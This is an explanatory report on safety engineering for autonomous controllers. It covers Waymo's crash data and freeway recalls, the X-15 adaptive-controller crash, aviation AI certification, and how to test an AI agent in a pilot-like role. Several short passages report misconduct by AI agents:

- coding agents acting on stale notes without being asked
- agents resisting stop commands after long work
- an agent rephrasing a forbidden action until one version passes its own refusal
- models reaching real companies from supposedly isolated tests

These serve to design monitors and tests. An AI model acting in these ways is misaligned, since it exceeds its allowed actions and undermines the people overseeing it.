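Driverless cars offer unusually good evidence about focused controllers because they share the streets with human drivers, whose crashes are also recorded. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

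Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require. It calculates the human rate from police records and estimates of how far people drive, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and still finds 82% fewer of those.

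The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, independently reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

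Neither comparison isolates attention as the cause. The institute's president mentioned that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive, but the study did not measure how much each of these contributed. Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in other ways too. They follow the speed limit and can get help from a remote worker. They sometimes travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. Waymo also could not adjust for the time of day, and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

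To estimate what attention alone contributes, researchers would need the crash rate of sober drivers who keep their eyes on the road. Waymo says it can't calculate that rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive that way. It can use NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, to show how such a driver would respond to a particular conflict, but not how often that driver would crash per mile.

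Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below the human rate, but the counts include every crash regardless of fault, and an attentive car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. This pattern is consistent with the cars seldom making the mistakes that inattentive people make, though a car that simply obeyed every red light and speed limit could produce much the same results.

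### Closed lanes on the freeway

The human rate in Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven far fewer miles. Its cars had a serious problem on freeways in 2026.

On April 19, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, eight days after an earlier incident. On May 18, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo reported two possible causes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

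Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software and began returning to freeways on June 25. According to the filing, the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more appropriate priority and slowed the car when it detected a possible one.

Slowing down on a suspicion is a sensible way to handle unfamiliar conditions, because the car does not have to be sure what it is looking at. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down needlessly does 1 unit of harm, including the risk from traffic behind, and that driving at speed through a construction zone does 500 on average. The car should then slow down whenever the chance of a zone is above 0.2%. But this works only if the car's estimate of that chance is roughly right, and a learned system can make confident but wrong estimates about scenes unlike its training data.

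The problem came back, with eight more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo released another update on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, as Wilkins reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that construction crews had closed with cones. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

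California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways from November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also stopped driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country, then recalled the software in all 4,488 of its driverless cars. On November 30, it was still working on a fix for closed lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Until that fix is ready, its remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

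Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane incidents, so the incidents would not have raised its crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways. A car could drive past road workers at speed many times before hitting one. A low crash rate is therefore good evidence that a controller safely handles the hazards it meets often, but it may not reveal a dangerous response to a rare one.

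Nothing in these accounts suggests that the cars' attention had drifted. Two other Waymo recalls show more clearly that noticing something is not enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down, but not stop. The second recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Most human drivers would have assumed that the officer was still there.

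The freeway failures also came in groups. Human drivers tend to daydream at different moments, so one driver may miss a closure sign and the next may see it. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place. A fleet might benefit from some cars with independently designed software to check the others. Random lapses would also make the cars' mistakes more varied, but only by adding new ones.

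### What a drone looks at in new surroundings

A policy generalises well only if it relies on features that still matter in the new conditions. Suppose every training flight ends at a red chair on a lawn. A drone could learn to fly towards the chair or towards the lawn, and either would work equally well in training. If somebody then moved the chair to a car park, only a drone that had learned to fly towards the chair would still head for it.

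In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (2023), Makram Chahine and colleagues at MIT trained several types of neural network to fly a drone towards a target by imitating a human pilot, with only camera images as input. They then tested the networks in surroundings that looked very different. Liquid networks transferred the skill more reliably than the other types. They appeared to have learned to pick out what mattered for the task and ignore the rest of the scene.

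In a liquid network, how quickly each unit responds depends on its input. A unit's activity x follows

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

where τ is the unit's basic time constant, A is a constant, and f is a learned function of the unit's inputs. This makes the effective time constant τ/(1 + τf). If τ is 1 second, the unit responds over about 1 second when f is 0 and over 0.2 seconds when f is 4.

The learned function f stays the same after training, so the network does not keep learning in flight, although the word "liquid" might suggest it does. The drones coped with new scenery by generalising from their training. They did so by being more selective about what influenced them, which is nearly the opposite of distraction.

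Selective attention can also be dangerous. Most of the background is irrelevant when flying to one visible target, but it can matter during a landing. If no vehicle ever crossed the runway in training, a policy might learn to ignore everything except the runway's outline, and then ignore a truck. The network in Air-Guardian, the MIT system that compares its own attention with a pilot's gaze, similarly tended to highlight only the goal. Designers can test for this by first changing scenery that should not matter and checking that the agent flies as before, then separately adding a hazard and checking that it responds. An agent that passes only the first test may have learned to ignore too much.

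### The X-15 that adjusted itself

Some changes in conditions are too large for a fixed control rule to handle. The X-15 was a NASA rocket plane that first flew in 1959. Dana's *The X-15 Airplane* reports that it reached 354,000 feet and 6.7 times the speed of sound in almost 200 flights. Moving a control surface had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight, but a small movement could have a large effect lower down at high speed.

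The force from a control surface is roughly proportional to the dynamic pressure,

q = ½ρv²

where ρ is the density of the air and v the speed. To damp an unwanted rotation, a controller moves the surface in proportion to how fast the aircraft is rotating. The constant of proportionality, k, is called the gain. The strength of the correction depends on k × q, so if q rises a hundredfold during a descent, k has to fall by about the same factor.

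The third X-15 had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted its own gain, which is the strength of its corrections. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that its corrections were almost too strong, and then lowered it. This let it find a suitable gain without measuring the air.

On November 15, 1967, Michael Adams was flying this aircraft when an electrical disturbance impaired its controls during the climb. The aircraft peaked at 266,000 feet, drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin in an upside-down dive, and the air around him was quickly getting denser. The MH-96 should then have reduced the gain, but the control system had begun to oscillate strongly, which prevented the reduction.

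The control surfaces had a limited speed, so they lagged behind when the controller commanded large, rapid movements. A late correction can make an oscillation worse. If the aircraft's nose swings up and down once every two seconds, a correction that arrives one second late pushes the nose in the direction it is already moving. The swings grew until the aircraft broke apart 10 minutes and 35 seconds after launch, and Adams died.

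In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a simulation that included a detailed model of its adaptive controller, the MH-96. They returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). The MH-96 had worked well on other flights, but nobody had proved that its adjustments would keep the aircraft stable. They designed a replacement using later theory that allows such proofs, and it kept the simulated aircraft under control.

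A textbook example, much simpler than their controller, shows how a proof of this kind works. Suppose an unwanted motion x grows at an unknown rate θ unless a control input u opposes it:

dx/dt = θx + u

The controller keeps an estimate θ̂ of the unknown rate and applies u = −(θ̂ + a)x, where a is a positive number. If the estimate were perfect, the motion would die away at rate a. The controller corrects its estimate by the rule

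dθ̂/dt = γx²

where γ sets how fast it learns. Now define a quantity V that combines the motion with the error in the estimate:

V = x² + (θ − θ̂)²/γ

Differentiating V gives dV/dt = −2ax², which is never positive. V can't grow, so the motion and the error both stay bounded, even if the first estimate was badly wrong.

The proof holds only if its equations describe the aircraft, and they assume that control surfaces respond instantly and sensors are perfect. Because x² is never negative, the estimate can only rise, and noise from real sensors makes it rise even in smooth air. Suppose noise makes x appear to be about 0.1, and γ is 0.1. The estimate then rises by 0.001 every second, or 3.6 an hour. After a long, uneventful cruise, the gain may be so high that a delay in the control surfaces makes the controller unstable. Engineers can prevent this by switching off the adjustment when x is small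 or by capping the estimate.

This controller has a single goal and never gets bored, but it gets worse during a quiet flight because it keeps learning even when the flight provides no useful data.

### Frozen policies, learning in service and retraining

If testers try a frozen policy in 10,000 simulated emergencies, their results still apply after a year in service, as long as the aircraft and its surroundings haven't changed much. But the policy will repeat any mistake until somebody replaces it, and every aircraft using it will have the same fault.

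Designers can reduce this risk by training the policy on a wider range of conditions. If simulated flights include jammed elevators and iced wings, the agent can learn to react to them before its policy is frozen. It then doesn't have to generalise to some of the faults it meets in flight. This helps only with conditions the simulator can represent reasonably well, and a policy trained for many kinds of damage may fly an undamaged aircraft a little less precisely.

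An agent that learns while flying an aircraft can respond during the flight to damage that nobody simulated. Retraining it on the ground would come too late for the crew. Pavlock, Larson and Less describe NASA flight tests of adaptive control on a full-size F-18 fighter. They think it could make flight safer after structural damage or the failure of a control surface.

An agent that keeps learning in flight no longer follows exactly the policy that engineers tested. It also helps produce the data it learns from, so it may mistake an oscillation it has caused for a property of the aircraft. A large fleet may end up with many slightly different policies, each needing its own checks. Engineers can limit these problems by letting the agent adjust only a few quantities, such as control gains, within a tested range and freezing everything else. The agent should also be able to return to a fixed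 setting if its adjustments make things worse, though that setting may not suit a damaged aircraft.

A language-model agent with a frozen model can still learn through its notes, as the island agents did, so engineers need rules for the notes too. The agent can hardly do without notes on the state of the current flight, but notes about how to fly can change later behaviour as much as retraining can. It would be safer to let the agent record the flight's state freely and have engineers review notes about how to fly before any aircraft uses them.

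The middle course is to record surprises while the cars are operating, change the policy offline, and test the new version before sending it to the fleet. Waymo's recall filings describe roughly this process. It lets every car benefit from one car's mistake, and people can test a change before passengers depend on it, but it takes time. After the first construction-zone incident on April 11, 66 days passed before Waymo began to install the new software, and at least 12 more cars entered construction zones in the meantime.

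A fix made this way can fail to cover the next case, as it did when the closed-lane incidents returned in the autumn. Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. After its cars illegally passed stopped buses, the company sent them a software fix in November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Claims Journal reports that the regulator has since opened an investigation into whether the fix worked, and that most of the violations it is looking at happened after the fix.

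Rare failures also make it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. The eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 amount to about one every 4.6 days. If incidents came at random at that rate, and the November 6 update had changed nothing, Waymo would still have had a 52% chance of going three days without one. The chance of having no incidents would have fallen below 5% only after about two weeks, or longer if incidents tend to come in groups. Engineers can learn faster by staging closed lanes on a test track, or by driving real ones with a person ready to take over. Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with a specialist in the car.

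It is also hard to decide what to collect. An agent could record every moment when its predictions were badly wrong, as a curious learner would, but use the records only for retraining. This would keep the useful part of curiosity without letting it steer the aircraft. However, a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may record no large prediction errors until it meets a worker or a machine. Engineers therefore also need reports from outside the agent, such as police citations and complaints from road crews.

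For most pilot-like roles, the best starting point seems to be a frozen policy that is retrained on the ground, with narrow adjustments allowed in flight where damage could make a fixed controller useless. How much adjustment is acceptable depends partly on certification rules. Until a fix is ready, an operator can keep the agent away from conditions it handles badly, as Waymo has done with freeways. An aircraft over the ocean can't easily leave unfamiliar conditions, so its agent needs to recognise them early enough to turn back or hand over to a pilot.

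## How should an AI agent in a pilot-like role be specified and tested?

Regulators in Europe and the United States have not finalised rules for certifying machine-learning systems in aircraft, but they have published enough to show what a designer would have to prove. Both favour systems that stop learning before they fly.

### What the regulators ask for

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned AI", which does not change in service, from "learning AI", which does. Under its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), engineers have to show that each version of a learned system is safe before it flies. They can't check each version of a system that changes in flight, so they would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA gave that problem a low priority and expected it to need more than three years of basic research. It thought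 methods for the most critical learned systems might be ready in three to five years.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that the rules would not let certified systems learn during operations. Developers would retrain a system offline, document each change, and monitor the system in service for declining performance. The agency does not say there whether a controller that only adjusts a gain within a tested range would count as learning. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments closed in March and that EASA had not answered them by September. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular parts of aviation.

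EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. In its 2024 guidance, a Level 1 system helps a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. A Level 3 system has full authority, with someone monitoring it remotely or no one monitoring it at all. The 2025 proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed new guidance that also explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

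The 2024 guidance also limits how critical a learned component can be. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level from A to E, where A is for components whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA said it would at first accept components trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only at level C or below. An autopilot trained to imitate recordings of pilots would probably count as supervised learning, so it could not yet be an airliner's main flight controller. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by Waller, lists aircraft uses that are much narrower than a pilot-like role, including spotting other traffic and recognising a runway.

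Regulators are cautious partly because they can't inspect a learned system in the usual way. Engineers normally break the requirements for an aircraft into requirements for each component, then trace each part of the design back to one of them. A neural network may have thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier European report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". It adds that the first dedicated aviation standard for AI, ED-324, was due in December 2026. Much of the evidence for a learned system therefore has to come from testing how it behaves, and "stays on task" is too vague a requirement to test.

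### Who watches whom

A Level 2 system relies on a person to oversee it, and people do this kind of work badly. The airline pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulator missed a quarter of their callouts in 16-minute segments. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic. By that standard, a pilot watching a reliable agent for eight hours is a weak safeguard.

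Having the pilot fly and the agent monitor looks better than the reverse. In Casner and Schooler's study, pilots reported off-task thoughts about half as often when they were nominally flying. This would also suit the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. However, it would do less to reduce the pilot's workload, and reducing workload is one of the main reasons for wanting an agent.

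The FAA warns against treating either arrangement as a crew of two, stating in its roadmap that AI "cannot be a copilot", although it can perform autopilot functions. One reason is that a system's designers are responsible for it. Another is that people who think of a system as human will expect it to fail as a human does. A captain may notice that a first officer sounds tired and check his work more carefully, but an agent that has lost track of the fuel may still report on it as fluently as before.

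### A monitor with a backup

Engineers can also use run-time assurance, in which a program small enough to verify thoroughly monitors the agent. The program lets a learned controller fly while the aircraft is in a safe region, and switches to a simpler backup when the aircraft is about to leave that region.

Suppose an airliner has an assigned altitude of 35,000 feet, and the monitor has to keep it above 34,700 because other traffic may be 1,000 feet below. Ten times a second, the monitor reads the altitude h and the rate of descent v. It then calculates the lowest point the aircraft would reach if the backup took over now:

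h_low = h − vt − v²/(2a)

Here t is the delay before the backup takes effect, say 1 second, and a is the upward acceleration it can produce, say 5 feet per second squared. If h_low is at least 34,700 feet, the monitor lets the learned controller's command through. Otherwise, the backup stops the descent and holds the altitude, and the monitor alerts the crew.

At a descent rate of 20 feet per second, the aircraft would lose another 60 feet before levelling off, so the backup has to take over by 34,760 feet. At 50 feet per second it would lose 300 feet, so the backup has to take over at 35,000 feet, before the aircraft has lost any height. An alarm at 34,700 feet would be too late in both cases. The formula holds only if the learned controller doesn't steepen the descent during the 1-second delay. If it could add 5 feet per second, the 60 feet would become 85, and a careful designer would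 use 85.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the learned controller. If it did so as soon as the aircraft was level, the learned controller might start descending again, and the two could alternate for the rest of the flight. In a crewed aircraft, the monitor could wait until a pilot agrees.

The FAA lists run-time assurance as a research topic and asks whether the monitor's model of safe flight is correct, how confident engineers can be that the backup is safe, and why, if the backup is safe, it isn't used all the time. The last question is fairly simple to answer here, because a backup that only holds altitude can't take passengers to their destination. But this also means that the backup is safe only for a while, and although holding altitude is a good response to an unwanted descent, it would be a bad way to handle a fuel leak.

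An altitude monitor of this kind could have stopped the descent of Eastern Flight 401 without needing the attention of the crew, who were busy with a faulty light. It would not have helped Northwest Flight 188, which flew past Minneapolis at a safe altitude. Engineers could add rules for unanswered calls and missed descent points, but the rules would cover only the failures the engineers had anticipated.

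A faulty altimeter can also make the monitor unreliable, particularly if the learned controller uses the same one. The monitor can't detect failures that have no simple measurement, such as the agent misreading a weather report or gradually coming to prioritize punctuality over fuel reserves. A program that could detect them would probably be too complex to verify. Run-time assurance can limit the harm from attentional drift or goal drift, but it usually can't detect either until the aircraft is close to a limit.

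### When engineers know the errors in advance

For a small enough problem, engineers can find every error before the flight. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A table lists the best advice for each encounter, but a full-scale table is too large for the computers in current aircraft. A neural network can store nearly the same information in much less space, but it makes some mistakes.

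Christensen and colleagues compared the network's advice with the table's at every point and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the system checks these stored answers first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. Their best networks were right for at least 97% of the points. With the corrections added, the whole system was right at every point and took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres.

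A system can therefore make no errors against its specification even if one of its components is wrong 3% of the time. However, the guarantee covers only the points in the table, and a real encounter will usually fall between them. The guarantee also requires a table of correct answers, which nobody has for a night crossing where the agent may have to combine a sick passenger, a weather report and an odd fuel reading.

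Neither method makes it easy to certify a learned controller. Engineers can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for one component by adding an independent one. EASA's 2024 guidance does not allow this for items within a learned component, so even a very good backup would apparently not qualify a learned controller for a role with level A or B requirements.

### Requirements for a night over the ocean

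Suppose an agent monitors an eight-hour ocean crossing while a conventional autopilot holds the course. The agent can read 60 sources, including gauges, weather reports and radio messages. It can alert the crew and draft messages for them, but it can't move the controls. The table gives six requirements for the agent, with invented thresholds.

| Requirement | Possible threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|
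| Prompt detection | Alerts the crew within 5 seconds, with delay growing by less than 0.1 seconds per hour on duty | Insert faults at random times throughout the flight |
| Coverage | Never leaves a source unread for longer than that source's limit | Check the log, then change readings one at a time |
| No unrequested actions | Attempts nothing outside a written list | Plant irrelevant notes and requests |
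| Response to priorities | Takes at most 1 second longer when it is busy | Add a serious fault during a minor one |
| Stop and handover | Takes its last action within 2 seconds of a valid command | Send commands in the middle of a task, including forged ones |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Alerts the crew and starts nothing new until they answer | Use kinds of fault that training left out |

Testers have to measure **detection delay** from when there is enough evidence to detect the fault, not from when the fault begins. If fuel leaks at 600 kilograms an hour and the gauges are accurate only to within 200 kilograms, no monitor could be sure of the leak for about 20 minutes. Testers should count missed faults separately, because if they only averaged the delays for faults the agent found, an agent that caught only the obvious ones would look very fast.

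To look for anything like the vigilance decrement, testers can plot delay against time on duty and fit a straight line. Suppose they insert 1,000 faults spread evenly over eight-hour flights, and delays typically vary by about 2 seconds. The uncertainty in the slope is then

2 / (√1,000 × 2.3) ≈ 0.03 seconds per hour

where 2.3 hours is the standard deviation of the times on duty. This is precise enough to rule out the growth in the table if the true slope is near zero. A straight line can miss a sudden change, so testers should also insert faults just after the software shortens a language-model agent's context.

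Testers should put each of the 1,000 faults in its own flight rather than packing them into a few dozen. People who expect frequent signals detect more of them, and an agent that has just dealt with 20 faults may also be readier to report the next. One fault per flight means 1,000 flights, or 8,000 hours. A hundred copies of the agent running in parallel could finish in 80 hours without speeding up the simulator. Testers also need flights without faults, to measure false alarms and to see what the agent does with its time.

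**Coverage** needs a separate time limit between checks for each source, because an agent that reads all 60 sources every ten minutes on average might still leave one unread for two hours. The limit should depend on how often the source reveals trouble and how much harm a delay would do. Regular checks generally find faults sooner than the same number of irregular ones. A simple program might check the altitude continuously while the agent compares the fuel with the flight plan every ten minutes and reads the destination weather every half hour.

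A log shows that the agent opened a source, but not that the value it read there affected what it did. Testers can check this by changing one reading to a value that should matter and seeing whether the agent's report changes.

**Unrequested actions** are easiest to define by listing what the agent may do and counting anything else as a failure, even if it turns out well. The tests should include temptations such as an old maintenance note about a fault engineers have already fixed, because coding agents followed up on such notes without being asked. A separate program should block any action that isn't on the list, and testers should still count the blocked attempts. Reading something irrelevant is less serious if detection and coverage don't suffer.

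Testing **the response to priorities** can reveal the kind of fixation that caused the crash of Flight 401. Testers could give the agent a failed cabin sensor to diagnose, then make the aircraft drift slowly off its altitude and measure how long the agent takes to respond. They should compare that delay with the delay of an agent that has nothing else to do. Being busy roughly halved the share of callouts that Casner and Schooler's pilots made.

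Some agents are least likely to stop when told to after they have worked on a problem for a long time, so a test that sends the stop command in the first minute would miss most cases of over-persistence. Testers should send it hours into the flight, when the agent is partway through a diagnosis. The agent should stop the diagnosis at once and give a handover report covering what is wrong, what it has tried and what it was waiting for. It should keep monitoring until a pilot or another system confirms taking over.

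To specify **unfamiliar conditions**, engineers first have to define the familiar ones. They call the range of conditions a system has to handle its operational design domain (ODD). For the ocean crossing, this might include certain altitudes, temperatures, kinds of message and combinations of faults. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps within this range, and suggests dividing it into small boxes and checking each one.

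The number of boxes grows very quickly as quantities are added. If engineers divide each of 10 quantities into five bands, they get 5¹⁰, or about 10 million boxes. With 20 quantities, they get about 95 trillion. The agent in the example has 60 sources, some of which contain ordinary text that nobody can divide into bands. Engineers can group the sources into smaller problems, such as fuel and navigation, but they could then miss faults that affect more than one group.

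The agent also has to recognise when it is outside its range. The European Cockpit Association worries that a system might stop giving answers at that point, or make them up without telling the crew. Testers can leave several kinds of fault out of training, then check whether the agent reports that it doesn't understand them. Somebody thought of these faults in advance, so the result is only a rough guide to how the agent would handle a fault nobody anticipated.

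### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the agent must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 faults. If its true miss rate is p, it gets through n independent trials without a miss with probability

(1 − p)^n

For p = 0.001, this drops to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without a miss are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. An agent with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing. For other small rates, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the rate.

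Testers have to decide in advance whether the test will allow a miss, because adding trials after a miss gives a bad agent more chances to pass. A test that allows one miss needs about 4,740 trials. If engineers retrain the agent to fix a miss, the new version needs a new set of trials.

The trials also have to be independent. Running a frozen control policy twice on exactly the same readings adds no information. If testers write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times with slightly different winds, but the agent handles every version of a scenario in the same way, they have effectively run 30 trials, which can only rule out miss rates above about 10%.

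An overall miss rate can also hide a weakness. If 2,990 of the trials are engine faults and 10 are fuel leaks, an agent that generally misses a quarter of fuel leaks could still get a perfect score by chance. Each kind of fault that matters therefore needs enough trials of its own.

Much rarer failures are impractical to measure by testing alone. Engineers generally aim for any one system on a large airliner to fail catastrophically no more than about once per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a human driver. If a certain kind of crash had never happened in those miles, this would show only that it happens less than about once every 90 million miles. Waymo also updated its software along the way, so the evidence for the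 current version is weaker.

A thousand simulators running at 100 times normal speed could get through 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. Language-model agents are too slow to run at that speed, but some control policies are not. The larger problem is that the simulator would have to model extremely rare events accurately. If it leaves out a type of icing that occurs once in 10 million hours, the agent will never encounter that icing, however long the test runs.

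Engineers can reduce missed faults further by combining safeguards. If an agent misses 1 fault in 1,000 and an independent monitor also misses 1 in 1,000, both will miss the same fault only once in a million. That figure again depends on independence. If the monitor fails for the same reason in just 5% of the agent's misses, perhaps because both rely on one sensor, both will miss about 1 fault in 20,000. Testers should therefore deliberately break whatever the two share.

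They can also run the agent on real flights, recording its alerts without showing them to the crew. Ten thousand such flights would give a good estimate of the false alarm rate. Those flights would contain few serious faults, so the miss rate would still have to be estimated mostly from simulation. The FAA suggests that developers gain experience with less critical functions and small drones before they move to passenger aircraft.

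### Lessons from human error

Safety engineers have long had to build reliable systems around unreliable people. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) propose doing the same with agents built on generative AI. They start with the "dirty dozen", a list of 12 common causes of human error, and find a rough equivalent of each in an agent. In their account, an agent is distracted when something in its context causes it to neglect its policies. It is fatigued when a decision requires more context than it can process, and complacent when it relies on what it learned in training and ignores newer information.

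These equivalents suggest useful tests, such as checking for complacency by giving the agent a weather report that contradicts what is normal for the season. But the causes and remedies may differ. A tired pilot needs sleep, while an agent given a long enough manual could be "fatigued" in its first minute on duty. The FAA's warning about expecting human malfunctions applies here too, and boredom is not among the 12 causes.

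When a pilot makes a mistake, an airline can blame or retrain the pilot, or it can change the cockpit and procedures so that the mistake becomes less likely or less harmful. AI researchers have mostly taken the first approach, by training models to behave better. Bellay and colleagues argue mainly for more work on the second. For example, a coordinating agent could give data-heavy jobs to specialised agents to keep its own context short. Another agent could check its plans, and restricted software tools could limit what it can do.

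They also describe a weakness that standard tests could miss. An agent may correctly reject a forbidden action, then rephrase it several times until one version seems acceptable. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of accepting each new version. After 50 attempts, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A test with only one attempt would show a 98% refusal rate. For a long flight, it would be safer to have a separate program count repeated attempts and alert the crew after the second or third.

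Their paper contains no experiments, so it can't show how much any of these measures would help. Altitude callouts in aviation are a remedy of the second kind, and experienced pilots still miss many of them.

### Controllers, monitors, advisers and trainees

The ocean-crossing requirements are for a monitor, and other roles need different ones.

**A controller** must never simply stop, so its defined response to unfamiliar conditions has to include flying the aircraft, such as by holding a safe speed and altitude until somebody takes over. Its tests have to measure whether the aircraft stays within limits, including when the control surfaces respond late. Testing only for prompt detection is not enough, because a fast reaction in the wrong direction can be worse than a slow one. Run-time assurance is most useful in this role because a controller's worst mistakes often show up quickly in altitude,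 speed or attitude.

If a monitor crashes or gets stuck, the crew may take the absence of alarms as good news, so a separate program should check every few seconds that the monitor is still working. Even a low rate of false alarms per check can also be a problem. Suppose a monitor checks for a fault once a second and raises a false alarm on 1 check in 100,000. An eight-hour flight has 28,800 checks, so the crew will get a false alarm on roughly every third or fourth flight. If the real fault occurs on 1 flight in 1,000, there will be nearly 300 false alarms for each real one, and crews will probably learn to ignore the alarms. Christensen and colleagues note that the collision-avoidance system now in use often gives false alerts, which adds to pilots' workload.

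**An adviser** affects safety only through the people who listen to it. For example, FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that Ryan describes, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Its maker says the pilot still makes the decisions. Such a system should be tested with crews as well as alone, because even good advice can make a crew perform worse if it arrives at a bad moment. Testers should compare crews with and without the adviser, and include cases where its advice is wrong. They should also count missed callouts, since conversation was one of the things that made pilots miss them.

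An adviser has more room to explore than a controller because the crew can reject its bad suggestions. For example, looking through unusual diversion airports during a quiet hour may turn up a better option. The adviser should be required to present these ideas only if they matter or somebody asks.

**A trainee in simulation** should be free to take actions that nobody requested, because it learns from them. Artificial boredom may be useful here, and penalising every departure from the task would discourage exploration as well as wandering. But the simulator must have no connection to real aircraft or outside networks. Engineers should confirm this by trying to break out of the simulator themselves, since Anthropic's models reached real companies from tests that were supposed to be isolated.

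Before the final tests, engineers should phase out any reward for novelty, freeze the policy and review the agent's notes. They also have to keep some kinds of fault out of the simulator throughout training, so that the tests can include faults the agent hasn't seen.
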